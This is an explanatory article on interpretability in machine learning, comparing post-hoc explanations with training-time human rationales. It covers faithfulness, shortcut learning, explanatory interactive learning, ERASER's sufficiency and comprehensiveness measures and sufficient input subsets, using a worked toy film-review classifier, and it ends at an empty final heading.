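# Post-hoc explanations and training-time human guidance: what each can show about a model's use of its input

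## What are rationales, post-hoc explanations and training-time guidance?

In machine learning, a rationale is a part of an input, or a written reason, that a person or model offers to justify a label or prediction. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a prediction, computed from a model after training. Training-time guidance is any use, during training, of human signals about what matters in an input. These notions overlap because the same human rationale can be used to guide training or to evaluate a post-hoc explanation.

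An invented film review can illustrate the main ideas: "Spielberg directs with care, the script is witty, the cast is superb and the ending is moving." A person labels it positive and highlights *witty*, *superb* and *moving*.

### Highlighted and written rationales

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, use the term "highlight" for a subset of the input, such as these highlighted words. The same person could instead have written a free-text explanation, such as "the reviewer praises the writing, the acting and the ending". Free text can include facts that a highlight can't supply because they aren't in the input. One example in the survey pairs a sentence about a dog running on a track with a sentence about the dog running around its yard. The label is "contradiction", and the written explanation is that people do not usually have a race track in their yard.

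Models also produce rationales, and using the same word for both causes some confusion. A person highlights evidence for the label and doesn't need to know that a classifier exists, while a model's highlights are supposed to explain its own prediction. Wiegreffe and Marasović report the objection that "rationale" implies human-like intent, which is one reason some researchers prefer "highlight".

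A model's rationale can also be a stage of its prediction rather than something produced after training. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) describes a two-step design from 2016 in which one network selects words from the text and another classifies the text from those words alone.

### The classifier

Suppose a simple classifier has one number, a weight, for each word in its vocabulary. The weights and one constant are its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To classify a review, the model adds the constant to the weights of the words present and converts the sum *s* into a probability that the review is positive, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If the constant is −1 and the weights are 3 for *Spielberg*, 0.3 for *superb*, 0.2 for *witty*, 0.1 for *moving* and 0 for every other word in the review, the sum is 2.6 and the probability is 0.93. The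 model therefore labels the review positive, as the person did.

Training produces such weights by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. For this review the loss is about 0.07, but it would have been 2.3 if the model had assigned the correct label a probability of 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters measures how fast the loss changes as each weight changes, and every training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Ordinary training doesn't use the person's highlights. If most training reviews that mention Spielberg are positive, a large weight on the name lowers the loss, and the labels alone don't rule it out.

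### Explanations computed after training

Neural networks have far more parameters and let words interact, so nobody can simply read a word's importance from a single weight. Attribution methods try to fill the gap by giving each input feature, here each word, a score for its importance to the prediction. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, sorts these methods into several families:

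- Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace a word and record how the output changes.
- Gradient methods use the gradient of the output with respect to the input, leaving the parameters fixed. A large value marks a word to which the output is sensitive.
- Local surrogate methods such as LIME approximate the model's behaviour around one input with a simpler model.
- Shapley methods estimate what a word contributes when it joins different combinations of the other words.

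For the toy classifier the input gradient is proportional to the weight, so *Spielberg* scores ten times as high as *superb*.

Researchers have also used attention weights as scores. An attention layer divides a total of one among the words and passes on an average of their internal representations, weighted by those shares. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argue that a word with a large share need not have a large influence on the output. They give a negative film review in which the attention on *waste*, from "what a waste of time", looks like an obvious reason for the prediction. They then constructed a very different set of shares that made *was* look like the main reason, and the network's output stayed at 0.01. *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) criticizes the design of this test because it searched for alternative shares separately for each text.

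### Plausible and faithful are different properties

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's prediction. Earlier work often conflated the two.

Suppose a separate program, trained to imitate human highlights, explains the toy classifier's prediction by marking *witty*, *superb* and *moving*. The explanation matches the human rationale exactly, so it is as plausible as possible. But deleting all three words lowers the sum only to 2.0 and the probability to 0.88, while deleting *Spielberg* alone lowers the probability to 0.40 and turns the prediction negative. The explanation is therefore largely unfaithful, though not entirely, because the three words do add 0.6 to the sum. Jacovi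 and Goldberg argue for measuring faithfulness by degree, because every explanation is an approximation and nearly all would fail a strict yes-or-no test. The measures called sufficiency and comprehensiveness are based on deletion tests like these.

The mismatch matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. They add that people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by judging its quality, since a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

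The large weight on *Spielberg* is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. In a real case, described in *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a word-weight classifier on film reviews and found *spielberg* among the words with large positive weights. The name of the actor Steven Seagal had a stronger negative weight than *failure*.

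Wang and Culotta tried to separate such words from real evidence by comparing sentences in which different words fill similar contexts. In one comparison, both sentences described a film working "under the direction of" someone, and both were positive even though one named Spielberg and the other Kevin, which suggests that the name does not determine the label. By contrast, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" came from a positive sentence and "it's rare to see a movie that" from a negative one. They list poor matches between sentences as the method's main difficulty. Shortcuts don't have to be names. *CausalSent* (2025) reports that in a large collection of film reviews the word "love" goes with an 18.4% higher chance of a positive label, although plenty of negative reviews contain it too.

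Testing on ordinary data often fails to reveal the problem. Test reviews from the same source as the training reviews are in-distribution, so the shortcut still works on them. Out-of-distribution data differ systematically from the training data, as reviews would if Spielberg made a bad film. If *dull* has a weight of −0.5, the toy classifier still assigns "Spielberg has made a dull film" a probability of 0.82 of being positive. Readers could not have predicted this error from the plausible explanation of the first review.

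### Human highlights as training material

Human highlights were used to train models long before the present debate. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, asked annotators to mark the words and phrases that justified a film review's label, and called these marks rationales. The marks were collected to train a classifier. Annotators made them after the reviews had been labelled but before the classifier learned anything, so a rationale is not inherently post-hoc, at least not in the sense that matters for learning.

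Their classifier, a support vector machine, also scored a review by a weighted sum of its words. For every highlight, they made a contrast copy of the review with that highlight deleted. They then added a training condition that the correct label should score higher on the original than on the copy by at least a margin μ, with a penalty for falling short. In the invented review, deleting *superb* lowers the toy classifier's score by only 0.3, so with a margin of 1, training would push that word's weight up. But the condition involves only the deleted words, so it would not directly change the weight of *Spielberg*.

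With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. When only half of those reviews had highlights, accuracy was 91.7%. The extra labour was moderate, as three of the four timed annotators took roughly twice as long to label and highlight a review as to label it alone. The result is solid evidence that highlights can help a classifier learn from limited data, but it does not show whether the classifier relies on shortcuts, because the 200 test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews.

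Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on altered reviews. Removing the highlighted phrases from the training texts reduced accuracy, as one would expect if the annotator had marked much of the useful evidence. Keeping only the highlighted phrases reduced accuracy even more, so the unmarked text evidently held information the classifier could use.

*Modeling Annotators* (Zaidan and Eisner, 2008) replaced the contrast copies with a statistical model of how an annotator chooses what to highlight. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) combined human annotations with attribution scores in neural networks by penalising large input gradients on features that an annotator had marked as irrelevant. This is a form of explanation regularisation, which means training with an added penalty when the model's attributions depart from human rationales. For the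 invented review, an annotator would mark *Spielberg* as irrelevant, and the penalty would directly discourage the model from using that word as a shortcut.

### The argument for guiding training instead

A common argument against rationales is that they come after training, and so cannot affect what a model learns, and that they cover only part of the input. The accompanying recommendation is to put human signals into training instead. The researchers closest to this argument each hold only part of it, often in a milder form.

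In support of the first premise, Ross and colleagues write that explanation tools such as LIME can expose a model that is right for the wrong reasons but "cannot correct the problems they reveal". Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, complain that most explanation methods give practitioners insight into a model but no way to act on it. The complaint is still current, since Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, want the field to judge its findings by whether they enable concrete decisions and interventions. An explanation on its own does not correct the model. In the toy case, computing a high score for *Spielberg* leaves the weight at 3, though somebody who sees the score may change the data and train again. Both Ross and colleagues and Rieger and colleagues build attribution methods into their training procedures, so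 neither group can believe that such explanations are useless for learning.

Work on collecting rationales supports the second premise. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) say in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales, that a rationale should by definition be sufficient for the prediction but may not include all the evidence. Wiegreffe and Marasović find that typical instructions to annotators encourage short, sufficient highlights and do not ask for complete ones. Zaidan and colleagues told their annotators that they need not mark everything and could skim plot summaries, and four annotators' averages ranged from 5 to 11 highlights per review.

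The invented review shows two senses of "partial". The person left *care* unmarked although it is praise, so the marked words omit some of the evidence for the label. The person also left *Spielberg* unmarked, which was right because a director's name is no reason to call a film good, but that word decides this classifier's prediction. A more careful annotator would mark *care* but would still leave *Spielberg* unmarked.

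The clearest advocates of the recommendation are Ross and colleagues and Rieger and colleagues, who want training to penalise wrong explanations as well as wrong answers. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make a related case that does not rely on human highlights. They object that post-hoc tools explain models that were not trained to be explainable, and they route part of a language model's computation through a library of more than 33,000 concepts that people can understand. Jacovi and Goldberg, however, regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim to verify with the same tests that apply to post-hoc methods.

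Earlier studies of guided training had mixed results, according to *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025). Ross and colleagues reason that constraining explanations should change a model's behaviour *if* the explanations describe that behaviour faithfully, and Rieger and colleagues likewise assume a truthful explanation method. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) warn that training may instead teach a model to produce plausible explanations while it still relies on shortcuts. The toy classifier can't fail in this way because its input gradients are proportional to its weights. But a neural network can have a gradient close to zero at *Spielberg* and still change its prediction when the name is removed.

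## Can an explanation made after training change what a model learns?

Producing a post-hoc explanation does not change the model's parameters. LIME, for example, fits a separate, simple model g and leaves the original model f unchanged. It makes altered copies x′ of the input x, runs f on each copy, and finds the g that minimises the sum of k(x, x′)(f(x′) − g(x′))², where k gives more weight to copies close to x.

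The premise is less convincing in practice, because people often train a model more than once. Someone can read an explanation, notice that the model uses a shortcut, and change the data or the loss for the next version.

### Retraining on corrected explanations

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, turned this indirect route into a procedure called explanatory interactive learning. Their implementation, CAIPI, works as follows:

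1. Train a classifier on the labelled examples available so far.
2. Select a new example, typically one about which the classifier is uncertain.
3. Show a person the example, the predicted label and a LIME explanation.
4. Ask the person to correct a wrong label. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, ask the person to mark the irrelevant part.
5. For each marked part, add copies of the example to the training data with that part randomised or replaced and the label unchanged.
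6. Train again, and repeat until the budget runs out or the classifier is good enough.

In the invented film review, a person would mark *Spielberg* as irrelevant, and CAIPI might add a copy that begins "Kevin directs with care". If the new name has a weight of zero, the toy classifier gives this copy only a 0.40 probability of being positive. The loss is 0.91, compared with 0.07 for the original, so retraining raises the weights of the remaining words. The copy doesn't lower the weight of *Spielberg* directly, but once the other words contribute more, a large weight on the name does little to reduce the loss on positive reviews and adds more to the loss on negative reviews that mention him.

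Teso and Kersting give a more exact argument for linear classifiers that separate two classes by a margin. Suppose two copies of an example differ only in the irrelevant feature and both lie exactly on the margin. Their scores are equal, so the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between the copies is zero. Because the copies differ in that feature, its weight must be zero.

They tested the method on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. In the training images the patch's shade depended on the label, while in the test images it was random. A neural network trained without corrections reached 48% accuracy on the test images. Adding one altered copy of each training image raised this to 82%, and adding three or five raised it to about 85%. In another experiment, two rules fitted every label equally well, so the labels could not show which rule was intended. Corrections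 pushed a classifier that favours sparse weights towards whichever rule the experimenters chose, but had little effect on a classifier that does not favour sparse weights.

These results are good evidence for steps 5 and 6. They provide almost no evidence about step 4, because the experimenters planted the patches themselves and simulated a user whose corrections were always right and complete. Step 2 may also be a problem, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut is often confident, as the toy classifier is at 0.93, and a procedure that selects uncertain cases could miss such examples.

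*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) later applied the method to a shortcut that nobody had planted. The researchers trained a network to distinguish healthy from diseased sugar beet leaves in hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs. Its accuracy averaged 99% over the two classes, which they found suspicious for such a difficult task. They computed attribution maps for the test images and grouped similar maps. For diseased samples, the network focused on the agar, the nutrient gel under the leaf discs, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that the gel reflected light differently under healthy and diseased leaves.

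A plant physiologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction and supplied masks of the leaf tissue. The researchers then retrained the network with a version of Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty. Accuracy on the original kind of image fell to 95%, but accuracy on images with replaced backgrounds rose. It rose from 81% to 87% when the researchers filled the background with the average colour of the non-leaf area, and from 50%, which is chance, to 82% when they used the average colour of the whole image. A network that used ordinary colour images still relied partly on the background after retraining.

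So an explanation made after training did change what a later model learned. But the case was favourable because the accuracy looked too good, the shortcut occupied a separate region of the image, and an expert knew that leaf disease should be visible on the leaf. Schramowski and colleagues state that the method assumes faithful explanations and feedback, and they concede that even scientific experts do not always know the right reasons for a prediction.

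### Can people spot a shortcut they do not expect?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, tested the step that the simulated users had skipped. They trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, after adding an artefact (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To check that a model had learned to rely on the artefact, they took artefact-free images that the model had assigned to other classes, added the artefact, and counted how many predictions switched to the associated class. They classed a model as relying on the artefact if more than 85% of predictions switched, and as sound if fewer than 10% did for every class and artefact.

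The study covered three kinds of explanation. Four attribution methods scored the pixels. TCAV, a concept method, measured how strongly a class score responded to a concept, such as a hospital tag, that the user defined with example images. Influence functions ranked the training images by their estimated effect on a prediction.

The researchers compared attribution maps using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. For hand X-rays with a tag, maps from models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map marking only the tag. With blur, the corresponding range was 0.13 to 0.21. Attribution maps can thus reveal a compact, visible artefact, but they are poor at revealing one spread across the background. When the researchers tested for each artefact by name,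 TCAV detected the tag and stripes but not blur.

Another comparison simulated a practitioner who does not know about the artefact and sees only images without it. On these ordinary hand X-rays, maps from sound models and from models that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.35 to 0.39 for three attribution methods and 0.75 for the fourth. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the problem. The similarity scores alone support this only for the fourth method, since the other three fall in the range the researchers call weak similarity. However, a practitioner normally has no sound model to compare with, so the differences between the maps may be of little use.

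The user study is more direct evidence. Two hundred participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some had been told about possible shortcuts and others had not. The attribution method in this part was SmoothGrad, which averages input gradients over noisy copies of an image. The median ratings were:

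| Explanation shown | Sound model, user not told | Shortcut model, user not told | Sound model, user told | Shortcut model, user told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. Its median rating fell from 4 with no explanation to 3 with any of the explanations, but a 3 means people were hesitant, not that they had identified the fault. People who used influence functions were just as hesitant about the sound model. Only people who had received a warning and used TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating below the middle of the scale.

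### False alarms

Spotting a shortcut also requires telling a faulty model from a sound one, and attribution maps often look similar for both. In the study by Adebayo and colleagues, sound dog-breed models given tagged photographs produced maps with a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the ideal map of the tag, compared with 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag. A highlighted tag would therefore have been little help in telling whether a model relied on it.

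In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. A watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on none. The networks in the first group learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Their score on a standard measure of how well a classifier ranks the two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

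Five attribution methods nevertheless highlighted the watermark in all three groups, giving it about twice the average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this importance across methods. When the researchers compared the first two groups, whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector, which has no access to the network, produced similar maps. Clark and colleagues conclude that the methods respond mainly to conspicuous image features, and they question earlier demonstrations in which an attribution map seemed to expose a watermark shortcut.

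However, an explanation that highlights an artefact may be faithful even if the model never learned to use the artefact as evidence, because a model can be sensitive to an unfamiliar feature. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a possible case. An explanation method located coughs planted in an emotion classifier's training data very well, scoring 0.92 on the same kind of scale. It also assigned some importance to a cough when the classifier had been trained on clean recordings, perhaps because coughs were rare in those recordings and so shifted the classifier's scores slightly. The explanation alone therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned a shortcut. To check, a researcher would need to alter the artefact and see whether the prediction changes, or test the model on data where the correlation is absent.

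### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, challenged the pessimistic result by replacing the human user with a trained classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to recognise which models relied on the artefact, and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

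The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of faulty and sound models, the lowest possible loss for the second classifier is 1 − D bits, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Real classifiers often had a higher loss than this minimum, so the researchers used accuracy instead.

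They tested three artefacts (a square, a stripe and noise over the whole image) on two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. On the first collection, attribution maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83, and influential training examples between 0.80 and 0.89. On the second, attribution maps scored at least 0.98 for every artefact. Concept explanations did worst, scoring between 0.57 and 0.74 across both collections. The attribution maps in the second collection allowed almost perfect detection even for images that lacked the artefact and belonged to an unaffected class, although the researchers could see no obvious sign of the fault in those maps.

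Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the similarity measures in the earlier study. They constructed ideal attribution maps and maps of pure noise for a simple task. On the measure for known artefacts, the ideal maps scored 1.00 and the noise scored 0.97. The new score was 0.82 for the ideal maps and 0.51 for the noise. This is a serious objection to the similarity figures, at least for images of this kind, but it doesn't affect the ratings from the 200 participants.

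The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether a person can find a fault in a single model without being warned about it. Cardozo and colleagues asked whether explanations contain information about the fault, and they trained their classifier on labelled explanations from 140 models, half of which had exactly the fault it was supposed to find. The artefact was therefore unknown only in the sense that nobody had described it to the classifier. A developer with a single suspicious model does not have such a training set, and building one requires having a particular artefact in mind already.

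### Recent user studies and automated searches

User studies from 2025 and 2026 show that people can handle later steps well, but they do not overturn the result on unfamiliar shortcuts. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), 713 people saw blurred photographs with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to accept or move it. Their boxes covered 75% to 78% of the true area on average, and about 69% when the original box was wrong. The order in which errors appeared made little difference. The classifier was fictitious and everyone knew that the box belonged on the face, so the study tested how well people make corrections when the right answer is familiar.

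In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) gave eight machine-learning researchers and engineers a tool for examining CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The tool listed the internal components with the highest attribution scores and let users weaken or strengthen them. Seven participants recognised that text pasted onto an image had misled the model, and all eight recognised a gender bias in its predictions of people's jobs. All eight corrected the predictions in both tasks by changing the model's internal activations for the image at hand, without retraining it. An explanation can therefore help people change a model's behaviour even when the model learns nothing. But the interface displayed the true labels and the faults were easy to see in the images. One participant asked for a problem they "genuinely could not figure out" unaided, and Labarta and colleagues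 caution against expecting similar success with subtler faults.

Other researchers are trying to make the search depend less on what a person happens to notice. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), graduate students marked spurious concepts in a model that makes its predictions from a set of concepts, so they could review a list of candidates instead of starting an open-ended search. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, automate more of the search. They extract the audio segments that best explain many predictions, have audio-language models caption them, and use a language model to find recurring concepts. In controlled tests this reliably exposed shortcuts such as using laughter to predict applause, although it would presumably miss a shortcut that the captions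 cannot describe.

*UNMASK* (2026) screens text classifiers by testing their behaviour rather than by using an attribution map. For each candidate cue, it selects examples that contain the cue but lack the label usually associated with it. It then tests whether the classifier predicts that label more often on these examples than on a control group without the cue. For the toy classifier, the test would check whether negative reviews that mention Spielberg receive more positive predictions than negative reviews that don't. The method can find a shortcut that nobody suspected, if the cue is among the candidates and the data contain enough of these exceptions.

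### How much of the premise survives

Post-hoc explanations cannot change the training run they follow, but they can change later ones, as the sugar beet case shows. But evidence suggests that they are an unreliable way for people to discover shortcuts they did not anticipate, particularly ones that are hard to see. This is a reason to consider guidance from the start. The physiologist could have drawn her leaf masks before the first training run, and they would have discouraged reliance on the agar even if nobody had known about it. Without the attribution maps, however, the researchers might never have learned that the masks were needed.

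## How much of the input does a rationale account for?

The second premise of the argument against rationales is that they cover only part of the input. This is a problem only if a rationale leaves out something the model uses, and a model may ignore most of the input. In the invented film review, only four of the 17 words have non-zero weights in the toy classifier. A rationale consisting of *Spielberg*, *superb*, *witty* and *moving* would therefore account for everything in the review that affects the prediction.

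### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The usual test is to delete words and run the model again. Let m(x) be a model's probability for the label it predicts from the full input x, and let r be the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues included two measures of this kind in the ERASER benchmark:

- Sufficiency is m(x) − m(r), the drop in the probability of that label when the model receives only the rationale.
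- Comprehensiveness is m(x) − m(x∖r), the drop when the model receives everything except the rationale.

The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score is better. A score near zero means the rationale is enough on its own, and a negative score means the model is more confident without the rest of the input. For comprehensiveness, a higher score is better.

The human highlights in the film review (*witty*, *superb* and *moving*) have a sufficiency of 0.53 and a comprehensiveness of 0.05. The director's name alone, *Spielberg*, has a sufficiency of 0.05 and a comprehensiveness of 0.53, so it is the better explanation of this classifier by both measures.

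An attribution method ranks words instead of selecting a subset, so DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the ranking and average the results. On a film review classifier built on BERT, a pre-trained language model, LIME's rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.19 and a sufficiency of 0.09, compared with 0.06 and 0.33 for random rankings. Attention weights matched human highlights better than LIME did, but their comprehensiveness was only 0.13.

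LIME clearly found words that mattered, but removing them lowered the model's confidence by less than 0.2 on average. Either LIME missed important words, or the reviews contain so much repeated evidence that the model doesn't need any one part of it.

*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) gives an example of repeated evidence, in which the task is to check the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages against an encyclopedia article. One sentence states that she married four times. The next states that her first three marriages ended in divorce and the last with her husband's death. Either sentence alone supports the claim, so a rationale containing only one of them can be sufficient and still omit half of the evidence.

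### Models that predict from their own rationales

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, made sufficiency part of the model's design. They train two networks together. The first, called the generator, processes the whole text and gives every word a probability of selection. The second, called the encoder, receives only the selected words and makes the prediction. Training minimises the expected value of

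(ŷ − y)² + λ₁ Σ z_t + λ₂ Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

where y is the correct rating, ŷ is the predicted one, and z_t is 1 if the generator selects word t and 0 otherwise. The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second long selections and the third scattered ones. Summing over every possible selection would take too long, so training samples a few selections for each text and uses them to estimate the gradient. The method requires no human rationales.

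Lei and colleagues tested their rationale model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. The model selected 7% to 14% of the words. For appearance, 96% of the selected words came from sentences that annotators had marked as describing that aspect, compared with 95% for smell and 80% for palate. An attention-based model reached 81%, 88% and 65%. However, the researchers had first filtered the training data to weaken strong correlations between the aspect ratings, which the model could have used as a shortcut. The good selections therefore depended partly on this filtering.

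The length of these rationales is also a poor measure of how much evidence a text contains, because the researchers tuned λ₁ to get selections of a reasonable length. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) describes a more recent version with an explicit setting for the proportion of the text to select.

DeYoung and colleagues call select-then-predict models "inherently faithful" because we know which words the second network used, so they do not compute sufficiency or comprehensiveness for these models. A footnote adds that this assumes the two networks are independent. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) also describes the design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification. This is true of the second network, but the first network processes the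 whole text, and an unselected word can affect the prediction by changing which words it selects.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) gives an extreme example of this. Suppose the first network contains an ordinary classifier that uses the full text. If the classifier labels a review positive, the network selects the first word, and if negative, the first two. The second network can then predict the label by counting the words. The rationale for the invented review would be *Spielberg*, and for a negative review with the same opening it would be *Spielberg directs*. The predictions could be as accurate as those of any classifier with access to the full text, even though the second network would use only the rationale. But the rationale would reveal nothing about why the review counts as positive.

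In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg call the result a "predict-select-predict" chain, in which the first prediction is hidden. They argue that no select-then-predict system can rule this out if training exposes the selector to the final task. Their argument shows that a hidden prediction is possible, but not how often it happens. In the ERASER tests, a version of the 2016 design trained without human rationales scored 0.92 out of 1 at classifying film reviews, while its selections scored 0.32 for overlap with human highlights. A hidden prediction could explain the gap, but so could a selector that finds real evidence and selects much less of it than people do.

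Glockner and colleagues' model largely avoids the hidden chain. It makes a separate prediction from each sentence, combined with the claim or question, and uses the most confident one. Other sentences can affect which prediction is used but not the content of that prediction. On fact-checking, the model was as accurate as a BERT model that used the whole document (both about 90%). On film reviews, its accuracy was 61%, compared with 90% for BERT, mainly because a review often contains evidence for both labels and the model cannot weigh evidence from different sentences together.

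The result on a third set of tasks was more suspicious. The human rationales for these questions always contain several sentences, yet the single-sentence model was nearly as accurate as ordinary BERT (67% versus 68%). Always giving the more common answer would have scored 57%. One sentence may therefore be enough for a model when it would not be enough for a person. Glockner and colleagues also note that the model may not use everything in the sentence it selects.

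Jacovi and Goldberg's own proposal, as *This Reads Like That* (2023) describes it, reverses the order. The model first classifies the full text, and a second step then builds up a rationale until the rationale alone produces the same prediction. The rationale is then presented only as sufficient for the prediction, and no longer as everything the model used.

### Sufficient input subsets

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, had already developed a procedure of this kind that works with any trained model. It looks for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of features that keep the model's confidence at or above a threshold τ when a neutral value, usually the feature's average, replaces everything else. The procedure applies only if the full input reaches the threshold, and it works as follows:

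1. Mask each remaining feature in turn and record the model's confidence. Permanently mask the feature whose removal leaves the confidence highest.
2. Repeat step 1 until no features remain, keeping a list of the order of removal. This is backward selection.
3. Start from the fully masked input and restore features in reverse order, beginning with the last one removed. Stop as soon as the confidence reaches τ. The restored features are a sufficient input subset.
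4. Set that subset aside and run the model on all the other features together. If the confidence is still at least τ, repeat the search among them. Otherwise stop.

Backward selection continues to the end because confidence can fall below τ and rise again as it removes more features. Stopping at the first dip could leave an unnecessarily large subset. The method guarantees that dropping any single feature from a reported subset would take the confidence below τ, but the subset may not be the smallest possible.

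How much of the input a rationale accounts for depends on the threshold. When the mask sets a word's contribution to zero, a threshold of 0.85 selects only *Spielberg* from the film review, and a threshold of 0.9 selects *Spielberg* and *superb*.

On one beer review, the procedure found three separate subsets, each enough for a neural network to predict a positive rating for aroma. When Carter and colleagues gave the network only the sentences that annotators had marked as relevant to aroma, it often failed to keep its prediction, so the human rationales were often insufficient for the model. ERASER's definition of a rationale as sufficient applies to a human reader. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* examines the separate question of whether a sufficient human rationale helps a model learn.

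Carter and colleagues make too strong a claim when they describe the collection of subsets as complete, meaning that it contains every sufficient subset. A complete collection would be a strong answer to the charge that rationales are partial, but a small example shows why the collection can miss some sufficient subsets.

### An example with three features

Suppose A and B are two words of praise in a review and C is a complaint. The model's confidence in a positive label is the logistic function of 4A + 4B − 3C − 1, where each letter is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is masked. All three are present and the threshold is 0.9. The possible subsets are:

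| Features kept | Sum | Confidence | At least 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4 | 0.982 | Yes |
| A and B | 7 | 0.999 | Yes |
| A and C | 0 | 0.500 | No |
| B and C | 0 | 0.500 | No |
| A | 3 | 0.953 | Yes |
| B | 3 | 0.953 | Yes |
| C | −4 | 0.018 | No |
| None | −1 | 0.269 | No |

Backward selection removes C first because doing so raises the confidence to 0.999. A and B are now tied. If the procedure removes B next, A is the last feature left, and restoring it is enough to pass the threshold, so the first subset is A. The remaining features, B and C, give a confidence of only 0.5, so the search stops.

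The procedure never reports B, although B alone is exactly as sufficient as A, because the stopping test runs on B and C together. Without C, the search would have continued and found B. This contradicts Carter and colleagues' statement that in models of this form, every feature that suffices by itself will appear as a subset. They prove a narrower result, that the features left over at the end do not together reach the threshold. The procedure can also miss overlapping subsets. If any two of three features were enough but no single one was, it would report one pair and stop, because only one feature would remain.

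C is also missing from the report. In models of this form, no subset includes a feature that counts against the prediction. A reader told only that A is sufficient does not learn that the review contains a complaint or that the model takes it into account.

Neither omission shows up in the ERASER measures. The rationale A has a sufficiency of 0.982 − 0.953 = 0.029, which is close to ideal, and a comprehensiveness of 0.982 − 0.500 = 0.482, which looks reasonably high. But A is sufficient only when C is absent. With C present, A without B gives a confidence of 0.5, and the confidence passes the threshold only when both A and B are present, so the prediction on the actual review depends on B as much as on A.

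A longer rationale does not fully solve the problem. A and B together have a sufficiency of −0.017 and a comprehensiveness of 0.964. Adding C makes the rationale cover the whole input, but sufficiency rises to 0, which is slightly worse. Comprehensiveness falls to 0.713, because removing C along with the praise also removes a reason against the label. The only rationale that contains every feature the model uses therefore scores worse on both measures than one that omits the complaint. Comprehensiveness measures how much of the *support* for a prediction a rationale contains. Methods that score every feature can at least give C a negative score.

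### Confident predictions from meaningless subsets

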